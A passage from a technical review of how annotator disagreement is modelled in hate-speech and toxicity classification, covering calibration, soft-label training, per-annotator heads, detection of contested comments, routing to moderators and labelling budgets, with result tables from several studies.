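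They then corrected the majority-trained model, first with temperature scaling and then with a more flexible map that turns the model's probabilities p into softmax(W log p + b). With three severity levels, W has nine weights and b has three constants, so the map has 12 parameters. Unlike temperature scaling, it can move probability between particular levels, which is useful because dissent is lopsided. When the majority calls a comment mild, 96% of dissenting severity labels are "moderate", but when the majority calls it severe, 27% are "mild".

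| Model | Total variation | Brier score | Log score | Share of possible Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.318 | 0.294 | 1.244 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.263 | 0.182 | 0.836 | 50% |
| With a map fitted to majority labels | 0.237 | 0.164 | 0.798 | 58% |
| With a map fitted to annotators' splits | 0.233 | 0.144 | 0.764 | 67% |
| Trained on annotators' splits, with the same kind of map | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.755 | 70% |

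Soft-label training clearly improves calibration against the annotators' splits. Before any post-hoc calibration, the soft-label model had a Brier score of 0.155, about half that of the majority-trained model. But post-hoc calibration to the annotators' splits lowered the majority-trained model's score to 0.144. The two methods mostly fix the same problem, and using both is only slightly better than post-hoc calibration alone. This small extra gain seems to be real, since it appeared in all five runs with different random seeds and averaged 0.009. Macro F1 on majority labels would not have shown nearly all of these differences, because the two models scored 0.685 and 0.696.

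The last column measures progress towards 0.069, not towards zero. Even a model that knew exactly what share πₖ of a large pool would choose each level could not match a sample of n votes. Its expected Brier score would be

(1 − Σₖ πₖ²)/n.

For a pool that splits 60–40 and a sample of five, this is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/5 = 0.096. Bisharat and colleagues estimated the average as 0.069 by using the observed vote shares in place of the pool's. That is probably too low, because a small sample of votes tends to be less divided than the pool it comes from. With five votes, the formula gives only four fifths of the true value on average, so a corrected floor would be about 0.086, and the last row of the table would represent about three quarters of the possible improvement. A model given only the text may not reach even the corrected floor.

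### What do the individual votes add?

Bisharat and colleagues trained two more models without the annotators' splits to check whether softer targets alone would help. The first used label smoothing with α = 0.1 and had a Brier score of 0.271 before calibration, not much better than the model trained on majority labels. This smoothing was light, though, and Kohli had found heavier smoothing more effective on sentence pairs.

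The second smoothed model used SORD, which spreads probability according to distance from the majority level. If the majority says "mild", the target is about 0.67 for mild, 0.24 for moderate and 0.09 for severe, however the annotators voted. Kohli had suggested similar smoothing towards neighbouring levels but had not tested it. SORD lowered the score from 0.294 to 0.167, close to the 0.155 of the soft-label model, which was trained on real splits. After each model received a map fitted to the annotators' splits, both smoothed models scored 0.143 and the soft-label model scored 0.137.

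An even cruder method takes the level predicted by the majority-trained model and outputs the average annotator split for that level. It has only three possible outputs but scored 0.154, as good as soft-label training without calibration. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that had never trained on these comments, improved from 0.342 to 0.149 with the 12-number map. Most of the match with annotators therefore comes from using the typical split at each level, and much less comes from identifying which comments divide them.

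In another check, the researchers removed one severity label from each comment before training and calibration, then tested how well each model predicted it. The soft-label model again had the lower Brier score, by 0.009, and did so in all ten test folds. Both models also predicted the hidden label better than the comment's remaining votes did, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.61 for the votes. The remaining two to four votes are a noisy guide to how the next person will label the comment, while a model can draw on thousands of similar comments.

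The models fit worst where all five annotators agreed, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split 3–2. These are substantial errors, since a prediction of 55% for the unanimous label, 35% for the next level and 10% for the last would score about 0.34. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to soft-label models rarely predicting near-certainty. Selecting unanimous comments probably contributes too. If 80% of the pool would call a comment mild, about a third of five-person panels will do so unanimously, and a model that correctly predicts 80% will seem underconfident in those cases. But its Brier score would be only 0.08, so this kind of selection can't account for most of the error.

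The benefit of soft-label training also did not extend to the 487 comments with the majority label "severe", for which a site would most want reliable probabilities. After calibration, the majority-trained model fitted these comments slightly better, by about 0.006, but it did so in only six of ten folds, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Men's and women's labels

The Instagram corpus doesn't record who gave which label, so Bisharat and colleagues used EPIC, a dataset of texts labelled as ironic or not, to see whether better calibration benefits different groups equally. Men and women labelled about the same share of texts ironic (32.3% and 30.4%), but the majority label among men differed from the majority label among women on 26% of the texts. The table gives Brier scores against the split of labels within each group.

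| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With calibration to annotators' splits | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on annotators' splits | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Results improved for both men and women, mostly from calibration. Soft-label training added a further improvement of 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. But the gap between the groups barely changed, at 0.037 with calibration and 0.038 with soft-label training. These models give one output per text, so if 20% of men and 60% of women find a text ironic and the model predicts 40%, raising the prediction toward the women's share moves it away from the men's.

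The gap doesn't prove that the model represents women worse, because a group with fewer labels per text, or more divided ones, has a higher sampling floor. Even a perfect model would have a higher Brier score for that group. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that judging irony has lower stakes than judging harm.

### Using predicted disagreement to abstain

Crowd-Calibrator (Khurana et al., 2024) uses annotator disagreement to let a hate speech classifier abstain when its output is far from the labels a simulated crowd would give. The crowd consists of 24 small networks, each trained on the labels of one annotator from the Gab Hate Corpus or Dynabench who had labelled more than 2,000 texts. All 24 networks take the classifier's encoder output as input, so they resemble per-annotator heads, except that the encoder was not trained on these annotators' labels.

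For a new comment, the method combines the networks' outputs into one distribution, for instance by averaging them, and measures how far that distribution is from the classifier's output. It then adds the entropy of the classifier's output, so that it also abstains when the classifier and the crowd are both uncertain. If the total is above a threshold, the method makes no automatic decision on the comment.

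On the test set drawn from HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, this worked no better than abstaining whenever the classifier's confidence was low. With the threshold set for 90% accuracy on majority labels, the best version classified 69.8% of comments, compared with 69.3% using confidence alone. At 95% accuracy, the figures were 46.4% and 48.4%.

Crowd-Calibrator did better on three other hate speech datasets, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of comments decided (higher is better). The area rose from 0.698 to 0.720 on one dataset, from 0.770 to 0.789 on another, and from 0.570 to 0.726 on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers. However, Khurana and colleagues report each result with the set of annotators that worked best on that dataset. The 24 networks were also trained on two extra hate speech corpora, which could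 help on unfamiliar text even if the annotators had never disagreed. Testing a single network trained on the same labels without annotator identities would have separated the effect of the extra data from that of modeling disagreement.

In the same experiments, training a model on soft labels from three to five votes per comment slightly improved ECE and the Brier score, measured here against majority labels. But the soft-label model was worse at abstaining, and at 95% accuracy it classified only 32% of comments. Abstaining depends on how a model ranks comments by confidence. For yes-or-no labels, temperature scaling changes the size of the probabilities but not this ranking, so it can repair calibration without improving abstention.

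### Are per-annotator models calibrated?

We found no direct calibration test of per-annotator heads or annotator embeddings, though one may exist. Bisharat and colleagues did not test such models, and Tao and colleagues left multi-annotator training out of their comparison. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a DisCo-based system, entered in the 2025 LeWiDi competition, that predicted a distribution of labels for each annotator as well as for each item. That system would have suited a calibration test, but the competition scored predictions for individual annotators as labels, not probabilities.

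Per-annotator models could plausibly improve calibration, because a model that ignores who the annotator is will usually be miscalibrated for each annotator, even if it is perfectly calibrated to the group. For the two annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's data with rates of 33.2% and 55.3%, an average probability of 44% would be about 11 points too high for the first and too low for the second. An offset for each annotator could correct both errors.

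Per-annotator heads could also make calibration worse. A head with only 50 training labels can fit them almost perfectly, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The averaged heads had low confidence in the HateXplain experiment, but the individual heads may still have been overconfident, because averaging alone can lower confidence.

A direct test would take the comments that a model gives about a 0.7 probability of being called harmful by a particular annotator, and check whether that annotator called about 70% of them harmful. The test should be run separately for each annotator, or at least for strict and lenient annotators. Pooling all annotators would cancel the two 11-point errors in the example and make the annotator-blind model look perfectly calibrated. Both models should also get temperature scaling before the comparison, so that a difference in overconfidence isn't mistaken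 for a benefit of modeling annotators.

### How much of the gain needs annotator distributions?

In the Instagram experiment, the Brier score fell by 0.157. Repairing overconfidence with corrections fitted only to majority labels accounted for 83% of that drop. Fitting the calibration map to the annotators' splits accounted for 13%, and soft-label training for 4%.

Bisharat and colleagues also fitted a single temperature to the annotators' splits, which lets us separate the effect of the type of correction from the effect of the labels used to fit it. The table gives the Brier scores of the model trained on majority labels.

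| Correction | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to annotators' splits |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (1 number) | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| Map (12 numbers) | 0.164 | 0.144 |

Fitting to the annotators' splits instead of majority labels improves the score by about 0.02 with either correction, and using the map instead of a temperature improves it by nearly as much with either set of labels. Bisharat and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of the splits to the map's flexibility, but they compare a temperature fitted to the splits with a map fitted to majority labels, so both the labels and the correction differ. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about which comments they used to fit the majority-label corrections. If they used the test comments, the scores in the left column are slightly too good.

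They repeated the main steps on EPIC and on ConvAbuse, which contains conversations with chatbots rated on five levels of abuse. The table gives the share of the possible Brier improvement reached at each step.

| Dataset | Temperature, majority labels | Map, annotators' splits | Soft-label training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC, irony | 63% | 63% | 67% |
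| ConvAbuse, abuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement that any method achieved on EPIC and ConvAbuse, and the map added nothing. With five levels, the map has 30 parameters, so it may have overfitted ConvAbuse. But the best method achieved only a third of the possible improvement on ConvAbuse, so this result doesn't support a general claim that calibration recovers most of the information in annotators' disagreement.

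Tao and colleagues found that the labels used in fitting had a larger effect. The table gives ECE against the annotators, in percent, for RoBERTa-large on ChaosNLI and a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10H.

| Temperature fitted to | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no correction) | 27.8 | 5.0 |
| Majority labels | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| Smoothed majority labels | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Annotators' splits | 3.2 | 1.5 |
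| One random vote per item | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Majority labels alone achieved 70% of the total reduction on ChaosNLI but only 20% on CIFAR-10H. Smoothing those labels by an amount based on the model's average uncertainty achieved nearly all of the remaining reduction on both datasets, without any annotator data. Smoothing was less dependable elsewhere, reducing the error left by ordinary temperature scaling by 9% to 77% across eight combinations of dataset and model.

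In the last row, one vote per item was as good as the full split, which makes annotator data much cheaper to use. This works because a temperature depends on averages over thousands of items, and single votes have the right average. Bisharat and colleagues found the same on the Instagram comments, where their map had a Brier score of 0.146 whether they fitted it to one label per comment or to all five. A site that has one person label each comment can therefore calibrate its classifier to the distribution of annotators, but a site that collected five labels and stored only the majority can't do so directly.

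## Can these models tell which comments people disagree about?

A model can come closer to the annotators' label distributions on average just by making less confident predictions for every comment, without learning which comments annotators disagree about.

Suppose three annotators label each of 100 comments. They agree that 40 are harmless and split two to one on each of the other 60, with the majority answering "harmless". One model gives every comment a 0 probability of being harmful, and another gives each one 0.2. The table shows each model's Manhattan distance from the annotators' split, which is twice the error in the predicted share of "harmful" labels.

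| | Model that always outputs 0 | Model that always outputs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unanimous comments | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60 contested comments | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The second model has the better average, but it gives every comment the same output and so can't separate contested comments from unanimous ones.

One simple way to find contested comments is to rank them by p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that a comment is harmful or offensive. This score is highest when p is 0.5. AUC measures how often a contested comment scores higher than a unanimous one, and an AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Temperature scaling can improve the average fit, but it can't raise the AUC on a yes-or-no task because it doesn't change the ranking.

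### Average fit on MuDAS

Bazaid and Zubiaga measured average fit and ranking on MuDAS, their sexism dataset in three Arabic dialects. The comments come from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's dress, and the sample includes extra comments that a language model had predicted to be sexist. All three annotators answered "not sexist" on 41.6% of the comments and "sexist" on 24.3%, and they disagreed on the rest.

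Two Arabic encoders, MARBERT and AraBERT, were each trained in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate head for each annotator. Averaged over both encoders and the three dialects, macro F1 on majority labels was similar for all three methods, at 0.751 to 0.755. The distance between the predictions and the annotators' actual split was 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with soft labels, and 0.470 with annotator heads. Annotator heads therefore mispredicted the share of annotators choosing each label by an average of 23.5 percentage points, compared with 25 for majority labels. The change in distance was statistically clear in only 5 of 16 comparisons, and in one of those the distance grew.

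The table breaks down the changes by annotator agreement for models trained and tested on all three dialects together. In that test set, 31% of the comments are contested. Negative numbers mean the model's predictions were closer to the annotators' judgments than those of the same encoder trained on majority labels.

| Model | Contested comments | Unanimous comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
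| MARBERT, soft labels | −0.258 | +0.104 | −0.007 |
| AraBERT, soft labels | −0.214 | +0.078 | −0.011 |
| MARBERT, heads | −0.086 | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| AraBERT, heads | −0.023 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

Soft labels greatly improved performance on contested comments and reduced it by a smaller amount on unanimous ones. Unanimous comments are more than twice as common, so the two effects almost cancelled. Soft labels would produce this pattern if they mainly made predictions less extreme.

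The figures in the table come from averaging each model's probabilities over three training runs. When Bazaid and Zubiaga scored the runs separately, soft labels improved MARBERT's average distance by 0.045, compared with 0.007 after averaging. Averaging makes the majority-trained model's probabilities less extreme, so that model probably gained much of the same benefit without training on any dissenting labels.

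The heads behaved differently when each model learned only one dialect. Their distance from the annotators' answers fell on unanimous comments in all six comparisons, although the fall was clear only for Egyptian Arabic, and it rose on contested comments in four. The scoring may contribute to this, because the output of a model with several heads is the share of heads that predict "sexist". If three heads each give a probability of 0.1, the output is exactly 0. A soft-label model that gives the same probability outputs 0.1, which is a distance of 0.2 from three annotators who all answered "not sexist".

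### Ranking on MuDAS

The next table shows both average fit and ranking, again for all three dialects together. The word-count model is a simple classifier that uses the words in a comment but ignores their order. Bazaid and Zubiaga also prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no training on these comments, to predict how many of the three annotators would call each one sexist.

| Model | Macro F1, majority label | Distance from annotators | AUC for contested comments |
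|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.702 | not reported | 0.600 |
| MARBERT, majority labels | 0.759 | 0.516 | 0.602 |
| MARBERT, soft labels | 0.773 | 0.471 | 0.641 |
| MARBERT, heads | 0.770 | 0.449 | 0.621 |
| AraBERT, majority labels | 0.771 | 0.476 | 0.615 |
| AraBERT, soft labels | 0.776 | 0.453 | 0.647 |
| AraBERT, heads | 0.777 | 0.445 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.809 | 0.398 | 0.601 |

GPT-5.6 Terra predicted majority labels best and came closest to the annotators' splits, but it ranked contested comments no better than the word-count model. Ties may lower its AUC slightly, because averaging its answers over three runs gives only a few distinct values.

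AraBERT with heads had the highest AUC in any test, 0.672 on Saudi comments, compared with 0.586 to 0.600 for word counts. Soft labels improved on majority labels in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 0.039, so the encoders learn something from them about which comments are contested. Heads did not consistently improve the ranking.

Annotators' slips can't explain such low scores. The MuDAS annotators contradicted themselves 6.6% of the time, which implies that about 3.4% of their labels are slips. If slips are equally likely on every comment, they account for about a fifth of the contested comments. A model that correctly predicted every annotator's usual answer would still have an AUC of about 0.89.

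On the combined test set, the MARBERT heads disagreed on 29% of comments, close to the annotators' 31%, although Bazaid and Zubiaga note that the heads tended to agree with each other. The greater problem is that the heads often disagreed on comments the annotators had agreed on. The published F1 implies that only about 44% of the comments that split the MARBERT heads had also split the annotators, compared with 31% if the heads had disagreed at random. The AraBERT heads disagreed on 21% of comments, and a similar share of those had also split the annotators.

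Marking every comment as contested gives an F1 of 0.470 on the combined set, and both models with heads scored lower. This baseline is a poor standard because a model can raise its F1 by marking far too many comments as contested. Only three of 16 encoder scores beat the baseline, all from soft-label models that predicted too much disagreement. In the most extreme case, AraBERT marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when the true share was 25%.

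### Severity and graded ratings

Ranking was even harder on the Instagram comments in Bisharat and colleagues' study. Nearly all of the comments have at least one dissenting label, so the researchers call a comment contested only if no severity level received at least four of its five labels. Their soft-label model's uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUC of 0.54. The correlation between its confidence and annotator disagreement was only 0.117, compared with 0.116 for a model trained on majority labels. Calibration greatly improved the fit to the annotators' splits but raised the correlation only to 0.143.

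With graded ratings, a model can predict how widely annotators' ratings spread, not just whether they disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted the variance of each comment's ratings from its text. Some of their models predicted the variance directly, while others predicted the whole distribution of ratings and calculated the variance from it. The table gives the range of rank correlations between predicted and observed variance. The last column is for a baseline trained only to predict the share of annotators who rated the comment above the middle of the scale.

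| Judgement | Ratings per comment | Models of the full scale | Yes-or-no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, 3 points | about 4 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.34 |
| Hate speech, 3 points | about 11 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity, 5 points | 5 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.29 |

These correlations are moderate, so the text contains some information about disagreement. But using the full scale only slightly improves the ranking of comments by disagreement, even where it greatly improves the average fit. On toxicity, the squared error in the predicted variance fell from 2.2 with the baseline to about 1.0, while the correlation rose by less than 0.02.

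The models also scored an F1 of about 0.92 at predicting whether a toxicity comment had any disagreement. Always predicting disagreement would score the same, because about 85% of the comments have some.

Zhang and Çöltekin also wanted to find comments that split people into opposing camps. Their opposition index is

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where the three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. Two low ratings, two high ones and one in the middle give 0.64, and an even split between low and high gives 1. One comment that scored 1 was a joke about Donald Trump and fake news, which three annotators called offensive and three did not. For comments with an observed index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Even a perfect model would predict less than 1 for many of these comments, because a panel of four or five people can split evenly by chance. The models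 may still be missing real opposition, but the size of the shortfall doesn't show how much.

Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that finding contested comments may require models trained specifically to predict disagreement, but this approach has shown little advantage so far. Zhang and Çöltekin's direct predictions of variance ranked comments about as well as variances calculated from predicted distributions. On the Gab Hate Corpus, a model that Davani and colleagues trained directly on disagreement did about as well as their model with a separate head for each annotator.

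### Why do the results on Gab look better?

That direct predictor's scores correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' disagreement. If the scores of contested and unanimous comments follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.64 on MuDAS corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. The use of different measures therefore doesn't explain the gap.

A possible explanation is that the Gab corpus contains many posts that hardly anyone would call hateful. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 posts are obviously harmless and that annotators split on 100 of the other 300. A model that gives the 700 low uncertainty and the 300 the same higher uncertainty would have a correlation of 0.51 with disagreement and an AUC of 0.89. Among the 300 doubtful posts, however, its AUC for identifying the contested ones would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

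The published figures fit this explanation. The average variance of the heads was 0.040 on posts that the model correctly called not hateful, and between 0.140 and 0.199 on all other posts. The average over all correct predictions was 0.049, which implies that about 91% of them were "not hateful". Together with the model's precision of 59% and recall of 60%, that share implies that posts correctly called not hateful make up roughly 81% of the corpus. The heads therefore nearly always agree on most posts.

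The other datasets have fewer easy comments. MuDAS draws on videos about gender and oversamples content that is likely to be sexist. Bisharat and colleagues left out 95,308 comments that most annotators had not considered cyberbullying, and their AUC is the lowest. In Zhang and Çöltekin's experiments, the correlation is weakest for toxicity, where annotators were unanimous on only about 15% of comments.

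This is an inference, because the datasets also differ in their labels, languages and numbers of annotators. Easy posts also can't fully explain why the heads tracked disagreement better than the baseline's uncertainty did, since both were tested on the same posts. A direct check would be to recalculate the correlation without the Gab posts that the model is almost certain are harmless. If it fell to about the MuDAS level, these easy posts would be the main reason for the difference.

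### Sending comments to human moderators

Davani and colleagues propose sending comments to human moderators when the heads disagree, because annotators probably disagree about them too. If the explanation above is right, this would mainly separate harmless comments from doubtful ones on a site where most comments are harmless, and an ordinary classifier can already do that.

The benefit is modest among doubtful comments. Suppose moderators can review a fifth of a set like the Saudi test comments, of which 34% are contested. If they used a model with the best AUC on MuDAS and bell-curve scores, about 55% of the comments they reviewed would be contested, compared with 34% with random selection. They would still miss about two thirds of the contested comments.

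Davani and colleagues also suggest changing uncertain "not hateful" predictions to "hateful", since missed hateful posts have a higher average variance than correctly cleared posts. But by the estimate above, correctly cleared posts outnumber missed ones by about 15 to 1. Even if only a small share of the correctly cleared posts have high variance, the change could add more false alarms than it corrects misses.

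Knowing how much annotators actually disagree may not help much in catching the classifier's errors. Bisharat and colleagues removed the 30% of comments that a site would send to moderators and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 0.770 when they removed the comments the model was least confident about, 0.750 when they removed those the annotators disagreed about most, and 0.772 when they used both measures. Using both was not significantly better than using confidence alone.

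With half the comments removed, the combination scored 0.828, compared with 0.797 for confidence alone. This gain is hard to interpret because removing the most disputed comments makes the test easier, leaving those with the most reliable majority labels. Disagreement should have had the same advantage when 30% of the comments were removed, but it still did worse than confidence.

Models make more errors on contested comments. In the Instagram data, the error rate on these was 1.9 times the rate on clear comments. But a model can also be wrong where all the annotators agree. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and both encoders classified correctly. Of these, 35 were religious advice or prescriptions about modesty, and all three annotators had called 23 of the 35 "not sexist". The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, and all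 three annotators had called 35 of those 73 sexist. Even a perfect detector of disagreement would not send these unanimous comments to a moderator.

A site therefore has to decide whether moderators should correct the classifier or judge comments that divide people. The classifier's confidence is the better-supported signal for correcting errors. Soft labels offer a small improvement in finding divisive comments, but the site would need several human judgements to confirm which ones are contested. Bisharat and colleagues recommend choosing comments for review by confidence and showing moderators the predicted distribution of labels. They haven't tested whether this improves moderators' decisions, and they warn that seeing the distribution could bias those decisions.

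## How many labels does a per-annotator model need?

Several people must label a comment to confirm that it is contested, and a model needs many labels from one person to learn how that person judges. Annotation density therefore has two parts, the number of annotators per comment and the number of comments per annotator.

### Two budgets

A project that can pay for 60,000 labels could collect three for each of 20,000 comments or ten for each of 6,000. For a comment that 80% of the annotator pool find harmful, the soft label's standard error is 0.23 with three annotators and 0.13 with ten.

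The project also has to decide how many people to hire. It could have 20 annotators give 3,000 labels each or 2,000 annotators give 30 each. Each comment gets the same number of labels either way, but the model learns far more about each of the 20. However, 20 people are a poor sample of the public, no matter how many comments they label.

### What can a model learn from 50 labels?

An annotator who labels 50 comments as hateful, offensive or normal, and who finds 10% of comments hateful, would give the model about five hateful examples to learn from. About one in nine such annotators would supply two or fewer.

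With an encoder that produces 768 numbers per comment, a three-label head has 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 parameters, or about 46 for each of the 50 training labels. A linear layer this large can almost always reproduce all 50 exactly, even if they are random, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the head will predict new labels well. Overfitting is somewhat less severe than the parameter count suggests, because training is short and the shared encoder already separates most hateful comments from harmless ones. The head may well learn what most people find hateful, but five examples are too few to show reliably how this annotator differs from them.

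An offset is a single number, so it needs much less data. With 50 labels, the standard error of the annotator's 10% rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or about 4 percentage points. Fifty labels are therefore enough to distinguish this annotator from one who calls 30% of comments hateful, but not from one who calls 15% hateful. Each annotator would need about 350 labels for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error.

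An embedding falls between the two, because it can reuse patterns learned from other annotators. Suppose 5% of annotators call 60% of religious jokes harmful, everyone else calls 20% of them harmful, and one comment in ten is a religious joke. If the model has already learned these two types, it only has to infer which type the annotator is. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Labels from the annotator | Religious jokes among them | Jokes called harmful | Probability that the annotator is the strict type | Predicted probability of "harmful" for the next joke |
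|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 71% | 48% |
| 150 | 15 | 9 | 94% | 58% |

After 50 labels, the best yes-or-no prediction for the next joke is still "harmless", although the annotator objected to three of the five jokes seen so far. The prediction changes to "harmful" between 100 and 150 labels. A real embedding would need more labels because it also has to estimate the types. A separate head would need even more because it has to learn from one person's labels that religion is the relevant feature.

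### Shrinking towards the average annotator

Estimates from few labels improve if the model pulls them towards the average annotator. Suppose annotators call 18% of comments harmful on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between people. If their rates follow a beta distribution, the best estimate for someone who called x of m comments harmful is

(x + 40 × 0.18) / (m + 40).

This estimate is the annotator's rate after adding 40 labels from an average annotator. The number 40 is 0.18 × 0.82/0.06² − 1, and it would be larger if annotators' rates differed less. The table shows the estimate for an annotator who called 10% of comments harmful, and the root-mean-square error of both methods over all annotators.

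| Labels | Annotator's own rate | Shrunken estimate | Error of own rates, in points | Error of shrunken estimates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 16.4% | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 10% | 13.6% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 10% | 10.6% | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Guessing 18% for everyone gives an error of 6.0 points. With ten labels per annotator, estimating each person's rate from their own labels gives twice that error, and the two methods break even at 40 labels. Something similar may explain why, in Mokhberian and colleagues' tests, per-annotator heads did worse than a majority-label model when every annotator counted equally.

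Embeddings get this protection by starting close to zero or, in AART, from a penalty on long vectors. Heads can get it too if their weights are written as Wⱼ = W + Dⱼ, where W is shared and Dⱼ is annotator j's deviation, and the loss includes a penalty λ‖Dⱼ‖². An annotator with few labels then gets roughly the shared head, while thousands of labels can outweigh the penalty.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that annotators with fewer labels were not significantly harder to predict, which seems to count against all this. However, their regression gives equal weight to six families of algorithms, so per-annotator heads make up only a sixth of the result, and one of the other families just predicts averages. The regression also weights annotators by their number of test labels. Since the test set is 5% of the data, an annotator with 50 labels has a weight of two or three, while one with 1,000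 has a weight of about 50. The regression could easily miss a problem that affects heads for the least active annotators.

### How many annotators per comment?

How many votes soft labels need depends on what the model is for. Kohli tested this on ChaosNLI, whose 3,113 sentence pairs have 100 votes each. For each of 2,179 training pairs, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 votes at random and trained models on the resulting soft labels. Kohli used five random draws and five random starting points for each number of votes, giving 25 models in all.

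Kohli then compared the models' predictions with all 100 labels on new pairs. KL divergence measures average fit. Entropy correlation measures how well a model identifies the items people disagree about, by correlating how evenly the model spreads its probability with how evenly annotators split. The table shows what share of the improvement from majority labels to full soft labels each number of votes achieved, on ChaosNLI and on the chatbot conversations of DICES-990.

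| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, average fit | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES-990, average fit | DICES-990, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| All (100 or 58) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Average fit levels off at about ten votes, but entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that average fit depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which takes only a few votes to estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the shares of the less common labels.

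A model can make up for some of the noise by learning from many items. When trained on three votes per pair, its predictions for new pairs had a correlation of 0.57 with the full panel's entropy, compared with 0.44 for three actual votes on a pair. With ten votes, the correlation was 0.61 for the model and 0.74 for the actual votes. A site that needs to know whether people disagree about a particular comment would do better to ask ten people about it than to train a model on ten votes per comment.

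Label smoothing did not improve the entropy correlation. The correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at five smoothing strengths, compared with 0.49 for majority labels and 0.64 for soft labels. Smoothing matched the average fit of soft labels only on the most disputed pairs. Even training on three votes per pair gave a lower average divergence than the best smoothing, 0.154 compared with 0.175.

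Adding a small constant to the vote counts was more useful. With ten votes, adding 1/3 to the count for each of the three labels reduced the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 obtained with 100 votes. Larger constants can increase the divergence when there are few votes. With three votes, a constant of 1 raised it from 0.160 to 0.209.

Only the DICES-990 run concerns harm, and Kohli calls it exploratory. The dataset has 990 conversations, 83.5% of them have a majority label of unsafe, and Kohli did not test smoothing on them. The number of items was also fixed in both datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to collect more votes per item or to label more items. For example, ten votes on each of the 2,179 ChaosNLI training pairs take 21,790 labels, enough for three votes on each of 7,263 pairs. The experiment also understates how many labels the small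 budgets need, because the validation set kept all 100 votes per pair. On ChaosNLI, that adds 46,700 labels, about seven times as many as the three-vote training set has.

### Do groups of annotators need fewer labels?

If individual annotators have too few labels, a model can pool the labels of similar annotators. Belay and colleagues do this with the clusters described earlier. They define the distance between two annotators as 1 minus their Cohen's kappa, then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort all the annotators into three or five clusters.

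The study covers 40 datasets, but it compares clusters with individual annotators on only 15. In the others, the same few people labelled every comment, so the study treats each person as a cluster of one. Six of the 15 concern hate speech, and the table gives macro F1 on majority labels for those six. Both the individual and the cluster models use a shared encoder.

| Language | Annotators | Majority-label model | One head per annotator | One head per cluster |
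|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 11 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| English (Gab) | 18 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo | 6 | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Oromo | 9 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 71.9 |
| Somali | 7 | 50.4 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 67.8 | 73.3 | 71.1 |

Clusters scored higher than individual heads on three of the six datasets and lower on the rest. Their average is 0.6 points higher, but it would be lower without the ten-point gain on Oromo. The English comparison is unreliable because the scores for individual heads come from another paper. The English majority-label model also seems to have failed in training. About 9% of the posts are hateful, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 47.5, which is almost exactly this model's score.

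Clusters have a clearer advantage in an ensemble, where each annotator or cluster has its own complete model. Cluster ensembles beat individual-annotator ensembles on five of the six hate speech datasets. The result on the sixth, Tigrinya, is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the cluster ensemble, 64.0 and 73.7, and the individual ensemble's score of 71.4 falls between them. This pattern makes sense because a separate model for each annotator can't learn from other people's labels, so it gains most from pooling.

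Clustering annotators also saves computation mainly for ensembles. With 11 annotators, an ensemble needs 11 models of 2.24 GB each, but with three clusters it needs only three models. Per-annotator heads already share one encoder, so clustering them saves almost nothing.

Clustering by agreement is also limited to comparing annotators who labelled some of the same comments. In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, each comment has five labels, so an annotator with 31 labels shares comments with at most 124 of the other 17,279 people. Clustering is therefore hardest in datasets where annotators have the fewest labels and would benefit most from it.

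### Choosing which labels to buy

Active learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by using a partly trained model to choose what people label next. Most methods choose only the comment, but when annotators disagree, who labels it may also matter.

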